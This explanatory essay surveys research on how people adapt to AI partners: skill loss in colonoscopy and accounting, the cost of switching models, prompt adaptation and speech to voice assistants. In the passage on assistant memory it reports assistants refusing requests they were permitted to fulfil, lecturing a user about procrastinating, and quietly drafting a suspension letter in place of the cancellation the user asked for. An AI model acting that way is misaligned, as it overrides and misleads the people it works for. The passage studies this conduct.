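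Most trials are too short to measure the later saving. The Decoder reports on a study of 26,000 students that compared changes in their marks after they began using AI. After six months, homework took 45 minutes instead of 64 and scored 18% higher, but scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The students chose when to start using AI, and those who started may already have been losing interest in school. If AI did cause the decline, students saved 19 minutes per assignment but did much worse in exams.

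Immediate help is the better choice for a task the person will rarely repeat, because people forget what they learn. Even the Middlebury students without AI scored 57% on the first test and 50% a week later, though the two tests had different questions. Someone who learns to fill in an unusual tax form will probably have forgotten how by the next time they need it.

Urgent tasks also leave no time for a lesson. A car that detects an imminent collision should brake immediately and can explain why afterward. And some people don't want to learn, such as a tourist who only wants a menu translated. A program that answered the tourist with hints would be a nuisance, and there is a separate question of whether it should teach people without their consent.

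Even rare tasks are worth teaching when they arise because the machine has failed. A pilot may almost never need to land without automation, but has to be able to do it at the first attempt.

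## What happens when the AI partner is withdrawn or replaced

People can lose a machine partner for a few minutes, as when a pilot loses the autopilot, or for good, as when an employer cancels it or its maker replaces it with a new version. Suppose Ben stops coming to work after two years of carrying tables with Ana, and her output falls the next morning. She may have forgotten how to steer a table through a doorway because Ben always did it. She may steer as well as ever but expect every partner to take the end that walks backward. Or she could learn to work with Ben's replacement but has neither the money to hire him nor a free week to practise.

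| What Ana has lost | A test that would detect it |
|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Time her alone before she first works with Ben, and again after he leaves |
| Transfer, because her skill fits only Ben | Time her with Ben and with a stranger, then do the same for someone who practised with the stranger |
| The means to switch | Add up the hours, money and mistakes it takes to get back to her old output |

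Comparing Ana's total output before and after Ben left can't show which of these losses she suffered, and they need different remedies. Practising alone would help if she had forgotten how to steer, but not if she couldn't pay for a new partner.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence on unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

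*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and, as part of a trial, used it only on some days. The researchers compared roughly three months before AI was introduced with three months after.

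| | Before AI | After AI arrived, switched off | After AI arrived, switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The trial assigned AI by date, but the "before" period was not randomised, and there were no comparison centres without AI. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking for adenomas, and didn't know why 37% of the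 patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The results with AI on make the cause harder to identify. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points on average. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, detection with AI should have risen above the earlier 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Either the doctors had become less careful even when using AI, or the later patients had less to find.

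Most of the fall also came from a few people. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest before AI. Doctors who have had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, whatever equipment they use.

It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies.

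If the fall is real, it affects how researchers should measure the benefits of AI. A trial run only after AI arrived would find rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, which would suggest that AI helps. But the same doctors did no better with AI than they had before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in published trials may come from doctors doing worse on the days without AI.

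### Replies and later studies

In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have been reallocating their skill. If a machine reliably spots adenomas, a doctor can spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, the change becomes unsafe only if the hospital lets doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

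Two later studies did not find a decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, so the doctors worked both with and without it, much as in Poland. Their unaided detection rate held steady, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving. But over three years, ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

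The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) draws a less reassuring conclusion from the Japanese data, suggesting that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. However, a cancer is harder to overlook than a tiny polyp, and the study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' matching missed.

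The other study, from Norway, is the only one of the three that took the AI away altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

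| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once they no longer had it, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start, so they had neither kept the gain nor lost any skill. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

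This is reassuring, but the experienced group was small enough that a lasting fall of about five points remains plausible. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and by the last phase they had been in the study for about two years on average, so normal progress could have offset some deskilling.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped. They suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, "deskilling" is a misleading word for it, because doctors who search less carefully after working with AI have changed a habit of attention but may still have the skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on, which fits this explanation.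 A direct test would take AI away from the Polish doctors for several months and see whether their detection rate recovered.

### Accountants without their software

Outside medicine, some workers have lost their software completely after relying on it for much longer. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, a specialised program had handled the firm's accounting for fixed assets such as equipment, including calculating how much value they lost each year. In 2015 the firm decided to replace it with a general accounting system that did not automate this work. The accountants had to do the calculations manually, typically in a spreadsheet, and found that they had forgotten parts of the job.

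The program did not use AI, but the case shows how a loss of skill can stay hidden. While the software worked, nobody had a reason to check whether the accountants could manage without it. A later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), explains skill erosion through automation as a loop. Reliance makes both staff and the organisation complacent, so people pay less attention to what the software is doing, practise less and check its output less carefully. Workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss of skill.

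The evidence comes from 18 interviews with 16 people, including two at the company that sold the software. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before they began using it. The new system also gave them more manual work, which they would have disliked even if they had remembered how to do it. The study supports the claim that they lost some skill, but it can't show how much. Even a modest loss could matter, because accountants can be legally responsible for mistakes in tax reports.

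### Changing to another partner

A person can keep every general skill and still struggle with a new partner. To measure this, researchers could randomly assign people to practise with agent A or agent B, then test everyone with both. Write Y_AB for the average score of people who practised with A and were tested with B. The part of their skill that fits only one partner is

$$\frac{(Y_{AA} + Y_{BB}) - (Y_{AB} + Y_{BA})}{2}$$

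Suppose people who practised with A score 20 with A and 14 with B, while people who practised with B score 16 with B and 18 with A. The first group scores 6 points lower with B, but both groups do better with A, so A is a better partner. The formula gives 2, so only 2 of the 6 points come from habits that don't transfer. Also testing people with a human partner and on their own would show whether practice with an AI prepares them for either.

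Few experiments like this have used AI partners. They need at least two episodes with each person, and most of the works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed stopped after one. In many of the game studies, people played with several agents in turn, but the aim was to compare the agents, not to measure how much changing partners hurts performance. Scores rose after people changed partner in the first Hanabi experiment, but that is weak evidence about the effect of changing, because people had only three games to form habits and were still getting used to the task.

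In the randomised brain-computer interface trial, accuracy rose even though researchers kept replacing the decoder. Each new version relied on the same brain rhythms, which is indirect evidence that a replacement may do little harm if it keeps the signals the person has practised. Nobody has tested that idea with people who have spent a year with one assistant. The worked example's 30-point penalty for being mismatched with later partners was an invented number.

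### When everyone gets the same advice

Repeated AI advice can also reduce what a person contributes to any partnership. A person's second opinion is most useful when they know something the AI doesn't. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, call this unique human knowledge. In their experiments, people who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their choices became more alike and they had less unique knowledge to add. In simulations based on these results, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

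A group can become less accurate even when each of its members becomes more accurate. Suppose 11 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote will be right about 92% of the time, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person improves by 10 percentage points, but the group's accuracy falls to 80% because everyone makes the same mistakes.

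People who give the same answer as an AI may be keeping a good objection to themselves, which they would raise again once the AI was taken away. If they have stopped forming their own opinions, the effect could last longer. Researchers could tell which had happened by asking the same people new questions without advice some weeks later and checking whether their mistakes were still alike.

An employer can easily miss this loss, because a manager who checks each employee's accuracy will see an improvement. The loss shows only when the AI is wrong and nobody disagrees, or when the firm replaces the AI and finds that staff have little to add to the new one either.

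### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The maker of an online assistant can take it away from everyone at once. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model people had used since May 2024, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced a final date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and most users lost it there on 13 February.

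OpenAI said that some of the customers who asked for GPT-4o back had needed more time to move work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The need for time is a switching cost, while liking the model's warmth may be a sign of attachment. The two often occur together, but a person can have one without the other. A novelist with no affection for GPT-4o may still lose a month's work because her way of drafting chapters depended on how it responded, and someone who chatted with it every evening may miss it badly without losing any work.

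One way to distinguish attachment from the loss of a working habit is to check whether people still object once they can produce the same work with the new model. If they stop objecting, they were mainly missing the habit. If they still want the old model back, attachment is more likely, though they may just think the old one wrote better.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which suggests that most people had adapted or had never minded. But the figure may include people on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If it does, the share among those who had the option was higher. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still hundreds of thousands of people.

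Neither protests nor usage figures measure lost work, and published measurements are hard to find. The calculation itself is not difficult. If a team normally produces y₀ units a week and produces y_t in week t after the change, its loss up to week T is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_0 - y_t)$$

Say a team writes 40 reports a week, and after a change of model it writes 30, 34, 37 and 39 before returning to 40 in the fifth week. It has lost 20 reports, or half a week's work. If the new model eventually lets it write 42 a week, it will make up the loss ten weeks after reaching that rate. A large firm can wait that long, but a freelancer with rent due at the end of the month may not be able to, even though switching would pay in the long run.

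The calculation also needs a comparison group that kept the old model, since output changes for many other reasons, such as a slow month for business. A maker could create one by moving customers to the new version in random order over several weeks.

A Palm owner could reinstall the original Graffiti because the software ran on the handheld. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's computers, so a user who had built habits around it could keep those habits only as long as the company offered the model.

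### Remedies and the evidence for them

Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." Several proposals are sensible, but few have been tested directly.

The most common proposal is to practise without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with it turned off. The Polish study is a reason to doubt that this is enough, because its doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, turning it off on some days did not prevent it. Deliberate practice on a known set of cases, with feedback on what the doctor missed, might work better, because doctors don't find out about an adenoma they overlook in an ordinary examination.

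Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. This would reveal a loss of skill that the combined figure hides, though it wouldn't prevent the loss. Separate records work better for a department than for one doctor. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change from a rate of 30% requires about 1,376 colonoscopies before and the same number after. A single doctor might need years for that many, so a test on recorded cases would be quicker.

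A machine can also withhold its advice until the person has committed to an answer. Psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing. Moghaddam and Alipour cite evidence that they reduce overreliance but people like them less. This may also protect independent judgement, since the person has to form an opinion first. For groups, Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the advice, and report that this worked well for both individuals and the group.

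Advance notice helps people switch. OpenAI gave no useful warning in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026, but comparing the reactions would prove little because so much else had changed, including that users had already had six months to try the newer models. Notice is most useful if people can run the old and new versions side by side and see which of their habits still work. It does little for people who have lost the underlying skill, unless it gives them enough time to relearn it.

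Stable versions go further by letting the customer decide when to change. OpenAI and other companies offer software developers dated versions of some models, which stay the same until the company retires them. The Cybathlon racers' progress is weak evidence that people benefit from a steady partner. A stable version also keeps its faults, and the longer people use it, the more habits they may have to change when it is retired. Makers could reduce the risk by testing each update on existing users' work and letting users return to the earlier version. Moghaddam and Alipour found that researchers who design adaptive systems rarely specify how they would test or undo an update.

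The remaining proposal is for different products to share conventions, so that a skill learned with one works with the next. Palm did this in a small way by selling Graffiti as an add-on for the rival Newton. A newcomer should also find it easier to join the Hanabi agents that relied on the literal meaning of hints, though the experiment didn't test switching partners after long practice. However, two partners who have worked together for years can often do better with a code of their own. Rival companies would also have to agree to share conventions, even though doing so would make it easier for their customers to leave.

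## How people adapt their prompts to language models

Someone who starts using a new language model types a request, or prompt, looks at what comes back and tries different wording. The wordings that work are conventions, like the strokes of Graffiti, but a Palm owner could learn those strokes from a one-page chart, and the new user has no such chart.

Prompt engineering is the deliberate version of this trial and error. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) describes some standard techniques. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples, such as labeled film reviews, before the real case so that the model continues the pattern. Other users tell the model to reason step by step. A prompt that works well with one version of a model may fail with the next, although tutorials and prompt libraries often present such wording as reusable. People may therefore have to adapt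 again whenever a maker retires a model.

### Copying a picture in ten tries

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this adapting is worth. In December 2023 they gave 1,893 people up to 25 minutes to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator, with at least ten tries each. The best fifth earned $12 instead of $4. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three systems, without telling them which:

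- DALL-E 2, an older image model from OpenAI;
- DALL-E 3, its more capable successor;
- DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 silently rewriting each prompt first.

Software scored how closely each image resembled the target. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2. That is about 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average result to about the 58th percentile. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and they were more likely to keep and refine their previous wording.

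Some of what people learned was very basic. The researchers had told everyone that the system kept no memory of earlier tries, yet many people's second prompts referred to their first, and scores dipped. From the third try, people mostly stopped doing this and scores recovered.

The higher scores could have come from the better model or from the different prompts. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table shows the average score for each combination, relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

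| | Images from DALL-E 2 | Images from DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **DALL-E 2 users' prompts** | 0 | +0.0084 |
| **DALL-E 3 users' prompts** | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

Changing only the model (top row) accounts for about 51% of the gain, and changing only the prompts (right-hand column) accounts for the other 49%. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts hardly helped on the older model, so these users had learned what DALL-E 3 could use, rather than only getting better at describing pictures.

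The even split is less certain than it looks. The published p value for the prompts' share (0.024) implies a plausible range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, which runs from a small part of the gain to most of it. The paper's fitted trend also puts the gap between the two groups at about 0.012 on the first try, before anyone had seen an image to adapt to. If adaptation then built up steadily, it would explain only about a quarter of the average gain. But the trend is a straight line, so it would overstate the first-try gap if most people adapted right after their first try.

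Having GPT-4 rewrite people's prompts erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, with a plausible range of 40 to 76%. GPT-4 often added details nobody had asked for or subtly changed the meaning. The rewriting was supposed to spare people some of the adapting, but GPT-4's instructions were meant to produce generally better pictures, while these people wanted a faithful copy. Rewriting may also have made the system harder to learn, because someone who changed one word saw a picture based on GPT-4's rewrite of the new prompt. A rewriter told that the task was copying might have done much better.

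### How much effort a better model deserves

Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple model of prompt writing. The quality of the result is

$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}$$

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into prompts. Quality can approach 1 but never reach it, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. If a unit of effort costs k, the user chooses x to make Q − kx as large as possible. At the best point, one more unit of effort adds exactly as much quality as it costs:

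$$\theta s\, e^{-\theta s x} = k \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = \frac{\ln(\theta s / k)}{\theta s}$$

This holds when θs is greater than k; otherwise, no effort is worthwhile. Substituting the optimal effort into the first formula gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs), which always rises as the model improves.

The paper states that effort rises with capacity too, but by its own formula this is true only up to a point. The rate at which the best effort changes with θs is

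$$\frac{dx^*}{d(\theta s)} = \frac{1 - \ln(\theta s/k)}{(\theta s)^2}$$

This is positive only while θs is below e times k, where e is about 2.718. Above that, a better model requires less effort. With k = 0.1, the turning point is θs ≈ 0.27.

| θs | Best effort | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.88 |

Improving a poor model makes careful prompting more worthwhile because the model starts to respond to it, but once a model is good, a short prompt works almost as well as a careful one.

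Suppose an upgrade takes a user from 0.2 to 0.8. If they keep their effort at 3.5, quality rises to 0.94. If they adapt by cutting their effort to 2.6, quality is 0.88. Adapting lowers quality by about 0.06, but the user is still better off because the effort saved is worth about 0.09. In the paper's appendix, the expression for the effect of adapting turns negative at the same point. The paper's proofs about skill assume that effort burdens users little, which puts users well past that point. Under that assumption, the prediction that skilled users gain more from adapting means only that adapting lowers quality less for them.

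The replay result doesn't depend on the formula, so none of this undermines it. But the formula explains the longer prompts only if DALL-E 3 was still weak relative to how burdensome people found the effort. It also represents adaptation only as a change in how much effort people make, but some of what they learned, such as not referring to earlier tries, took no extra effort.

### Shorter requests and longer briefs

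If the formula is roughly right, people should eventually put less into their prompts as models improve. Šekrst and Karlić found signs of this when they compared 1,000 prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share publicly. In 2025, people were 14.9 percentage points more likely to let the model infer the action they wanted instead of naming it. For example, someone might paste in the lyrics of a foreign song without asking for a translation. People also wrote more fragments and were less polite.

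The two samples come from different conversations, so they can't show that any one person changed. The 2025 sample also contains more follow-up messages, which can rely on the earlier conversation, but the difference of 4.5 percentage points is too small to explain the whole shift. The most likely explanation is that models became better at guessing and people learned they could leave more out.

For long jobs, people give an AI more detailed instructions than they would give a colleague. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who were early adopters of AI to write two briefs for a large project, one for a colleague and one for an AI system. The colleague's brief was like a compass, giving the goal and letting the colleague decide how to reach it. The AI's brief was more like railway tracks, with detailed steps and rules to stop it going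 astray. One participant, who expected an AI to "just steamroll right ahead," gave it everything in the colleague's brief and added orders to report at least once a day, say what it was stuck on, and never make assumptions.

Nobody ran these briefs on an AI, so the study shows only what people believe an AI needs. Some of the instructions may be habits people formed with weaker models. Participants liked not having to motivate an AI as they would a colleague, but they wanted it to question unclear goals before starting work.

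People may put more detail into long briefs than into quick requests because a vague brief can waste a day, while a vague question wastes only a few seconds. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, found a similar pattern in 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from April and May 2026. Most people gave a loosely worded goal and asked for everything at once. In high-stakes tasks, their wording was more specific and conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones.

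Shao and colleagues also classified who led each conversation. The person led with the AI assisting in 72% of conversations, and the AI worked with little or no human involvement in 18%. When the task was making slide presentations, the AI worked with little or no human involvement in 59%. The sample leaves out Claude Code and Cowork, products in which Claude works as an agent, so AI-led work may be more common across all of Claude's products.

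"Leading" in that study means directing the work, not getting the other partner to adapt. Someone who rewrites a request three times until Claude understands it is directing the work and also doing the adapting. People's responses to misunderstandings and other setbacks are more informative about who adapts. Such friction occurred in about half of the conversations, and users actively tried to fix it in 79% of those.

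Users most often supplied missing information or corrected the AI directly, and 62% of these repairs led to something productive. Challenging the AI's reasoning did so 82% of the time. Rewording the request was less successful, which suggests that saying what went wrong works better than searching for the right wording. But users chose their own responses, and some problems are easier to fix than others, which may explain some of the difference. An AI system also did the classifying, and the researchers had refined its instructions until its labels matched their own on samples of ten conversations. That is weak evidence that it classified the other quarter of a million accurately.

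### Whether models learn to say less

Two people who talk regularly share the adapting. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gives the example of a patient who at first asks a nurse for the back-pain medicine in the small blue bottle, and a week later just asks for "back meds". Researchers study this shortening with reference games, in which one player describes a picture and the other tries to pick it out from similar ones. The same pictures come up in later rounds.

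Hua and Artzi tested five models that could process images. As people shortened their descriptions, GPT-4 understood them almost as well as human listeners did. But none of the five models shortened its own descriptions without being told to, and three made them longer. The strongest models produced short, stable descriptions only when instructed to shorten every message and reuse earlier words.

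Newer models still have trouble, especially when paired with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs took turns describing ten abstract figures to each other over five rounds. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

| Pair | Words per description, first and last round | Correct choices, first and last round |
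|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20, then 6 | 81%, then 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 58, then 56 | 56%, then 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | About 30 in the last round | 54%, then about 70% |

The copies of GPT-5 developed conventions, since they reused each other's words and became almost perfectly accurate, but they didn't shorten those conventions. The mixed pairs did worst. People tended to compare a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed its triangles and angles. People often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

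Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep its messages short. Mixed pairs' messages became as short as those between two people. The pairs' accuracy improved but remained well below that of human pairs, so wordiness was only part of the problem. The partners may also have seen different things in the same figure.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, let 89 pairs chat freely while matching pictures of baskets. Only the human pairs became both more accurate and more efficient. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes went through the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new words to its descriptions. Some people tried asking questions and then gave up. The model was at a disadvantage because its reasoning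 was switched off and it could no longer see the pictures from earlier rounds.

A follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), restored those pictures and had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 each play with a copy of itself. When told to be concise but informative, GPT-5.5 still used an average of 710 words a round. When required to make its descriptions ever shorter, it used 76% fewer words and was still 97.5% accurate in the last round. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, but the models could clearly be brief and weren't until they were explicitly told to shorten their descriptions. Because no people played, the experiment doesn't show that a person would have understood the short versions.

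One likely reason is that models have no incentive to keep their messages short. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave a model that incentive by training it to favour the shortest description that still led a simulated listener to the right picture. With human listeners, the model's messages shrank by 41% over a game with photographs and by 29% over one with abstract figures, while listeners made more correct choices. When the researchers trained a model for success alone, its messages grew by 7%.

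Models can also learn from human dialogue to shorten repeated references. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained two smaller models on television scripts, in which characters mention something in full and later refer to it briefly. In a word-guessing game, the models shortened their messages by 26% and 14%. The better one finished at 31 characters a message, compared with 17 for people. The comparison makes people look better than they would if the researchers had not excluded the 35.5% of human games in which players kept changing their wording.

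Language models can now shorten their references if they are trained or explicitly told to, but the general-purpose models in these tests, up to GPT-5.5, did not do so reliably on their own. People do some of the adapting for them. Jones and colleagues found that people wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people. The basket follow-up cites a puzzle experiment with GPT-4.1 in which people were more likely to adopt the AI's names for things than the AI was to adopt theirs. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) cites evidence that people's wording in typed chats moves towards a model's about as much as it moves towards another person's. Some of these changes may carry over into everyday vocabulary.

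### When an assistant remembers too well

Memory should reduce the amount of adapting people have to do. An assistant that keeps a record of earlier conversations can learn that someone likes short answers or works in Spanish, so the person doesn't have to explain it again. But the record describes the person as they were, and an assistant that is too sure of it may follow an old preference even when the person asks for something different.

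Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its picture of a user override the user's current instruction without the user's permission. Permission matters because a user might well ask an assistant to hold them to an earlier rule, such as not buying anything after midnight.

Yang collected 118 public reports of intent-related problems with AI systems, along with cases in which users had agreed to the assistant carrying earlier context forward. In one of the problem reports, a user asked for a last image prompt, and the assistant refused, listed the day's earlier "final" attempts and accused the user of procrastinating. In another, an assistant cited a remark about sleeping badly when it refused an unrelated technical request. Yang selected these reports from thousands of search results, so they can't show how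 common the problem is. In controlled tests, six models generally retained views they had formed earlier in the conversation but differed in whether they acted on them, with some resisting the new request and others altering what they produced.

An experiment with 360 people compared an assistant that openly resisted an instruction with one that wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent carried out the instruction. When it wrote the suspension letter, people sent about as many letters as usual, and 75% sent the AI's version.

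The assistant may have persuaded many of them that suspension was a better idea. But 11 people sent the suspension letter even though they said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. A company that counted only completed tasks would have recorded those 11 as successes.

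## How people change their speech and writing around machines

People who talk to a voice assistant, unlike those who type a prompt, have to produce sounds that its software can turn into the right words, and they often change their voices to do it. They may speak more loudly or slowly than they would to a person, pronounce words more carefully, or switch accents. Linguists use the term "register" for a style of speech that people keep for one kind of listener or situation, such as the high, sing-song voice many adults use with babies.

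### Talking to Siri and talking to Melissa

Everyday conversations can't easily show whether people have a register for machines, because a device may make more mistakes than a person does. Cohn, Segedin and Zellou (2022), in *Acoustic-phonetic properties of Siri- and human-directed speech*, removed that difference by having 30 students talk to recordings. A student read out a sentence such as "The word is Todd", a screen showed the word the partner had supposedly heard, and the student repeated the sentence. The partner had Siri's voice in one half of the session and the voice of a woman called Melissa in the other. Because nobody was really listening, the study could have each partner get the same number of words wrong, eight out of 56.

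The students still spoke louder to Siri, by about 3 decibels according to the published model, and with slightly flatter pitch, but they didn't lengthen their vowels. In a separate test, 23 other students who heard only the voices expected Siri to understand them less well than Melissa, by about 40 points out of 100. The speakers therefore seem to have adapted to how well they expected to be understood. They even got louder with Siri during the session, although it made no more mistakes than Melissa.

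Three related experiments presented the device in different ways. Cohn and Zellou's *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments* used recorded responses in which half the words were wrong. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) used a real Amazon Echo and a real experimenter, both following the same script. In an experiment described by AIP Publishing (2024), Black American adults who had had trouble with voice technology imagined speaking to each listener.

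| Device | People | Words misheard | Speech to the device, compared with speech to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Siri voice | 30 students | 14% | Louder, flatter pitch |
| Recorded Alexa voice | 53 people | 50% | Slower, higher and more varied pitch |
| Amazon Echo | 117 adults and children | 17% | Longer, higher-pitched sentences |
| Imagined assistant | 19 Black American adults | None | Slower, flatter pitch |

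Slower speech is the most common change. Results on pitch conflict. The Echo researchers suggest this may be because adults raise their pitch mainly when a device makes many mistakes.

In the Echo experiment, children aged 7 to 12 raised their pitch more than adults did, by an estimated four times as much, though the margin of error is wide. The children raised it further after the device misheard them. The researchers attributed the difference between children and adults to experience, since speech recognisers misunderstand children more often. Children were no more likely than adults to think Alexa seemed like a real person, so that belief doesn't explain the difference.

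*African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (Cohn and Mengesha, 2024) found no link between how much the Black American adults changed their speech and how often they reported recognition errors. This fits the idea that people switch to a fixed way of speaking for machines. But the experiment had only 19 people, too few to rule out a link, and all of them had already had recognition problems.

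### Whether careful speech helps

The researchers scripted any mistakes in these experiments, so the results can't show whether a real recogniser would have recognised the adjusted speech more accurately. An older German experiment suggests that it might have been less accurate. Soltau and Waibel, in *On the Influence of Hyperarticulated Speech on Recognition Performance*, told people that the computer had confused two similar words, such as *Mut* (courage) and *Wut* (rage), and asked them to repeat the right one. Across 20 test speakers, the recogniser got 80.5% of ordinary words right but only 74.7% of the careful repetitions. Its accuracy was significantly lower on careful speech for 12 speakers and higher for two.

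The recogniser had been trained on ordinary speech, not exaggerated speech. When users responded to an error by exaggerating their speech, as people naturally do, they made another error more likely. The experiment dates from the 1990s, however, and recognisers have since been trained on far more varied speech.

Speaking clearly can also help. Zellou and Lahrouchi (2024), in *Linguistic disparities in cross-language automatic speech recognition transfer from Arabic to Tashlhiyt*, recorded four speakers of Tashlhiyt, a Moroccan language, and tested a commercial Arabic speech recogniser on the recordings. It did better with clear speech than with fast, casual speech. The two results are compatible if clear speech is easier to recognise than casual speech, but exaggerated speech no longer resembles the recogniser's training data.

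People may also misjudge which changes will help. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) compared slowing a whole sentence with changing its timing only at chosen points. Second-language listeners thought the general slowdown was easier to understand, although it increased their errors. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, did best with a general slowdown or with none. A speaker who relies on what seems to help people could therefore choose the wrong strategy for a machine.

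Some software now relies on people speaking differently to machines. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a program that decides whether someone is addressing a device or another person, partly by detecting the louder, slower speech that people use with machines. Users may find this convenient, but it gives them a reason to keep speaking that way even when speech recognition no longer requires it, because the device might not respond if they speak as they would to a friend.

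### Unequal error rates

Engineers usually measure recognition by word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I), then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

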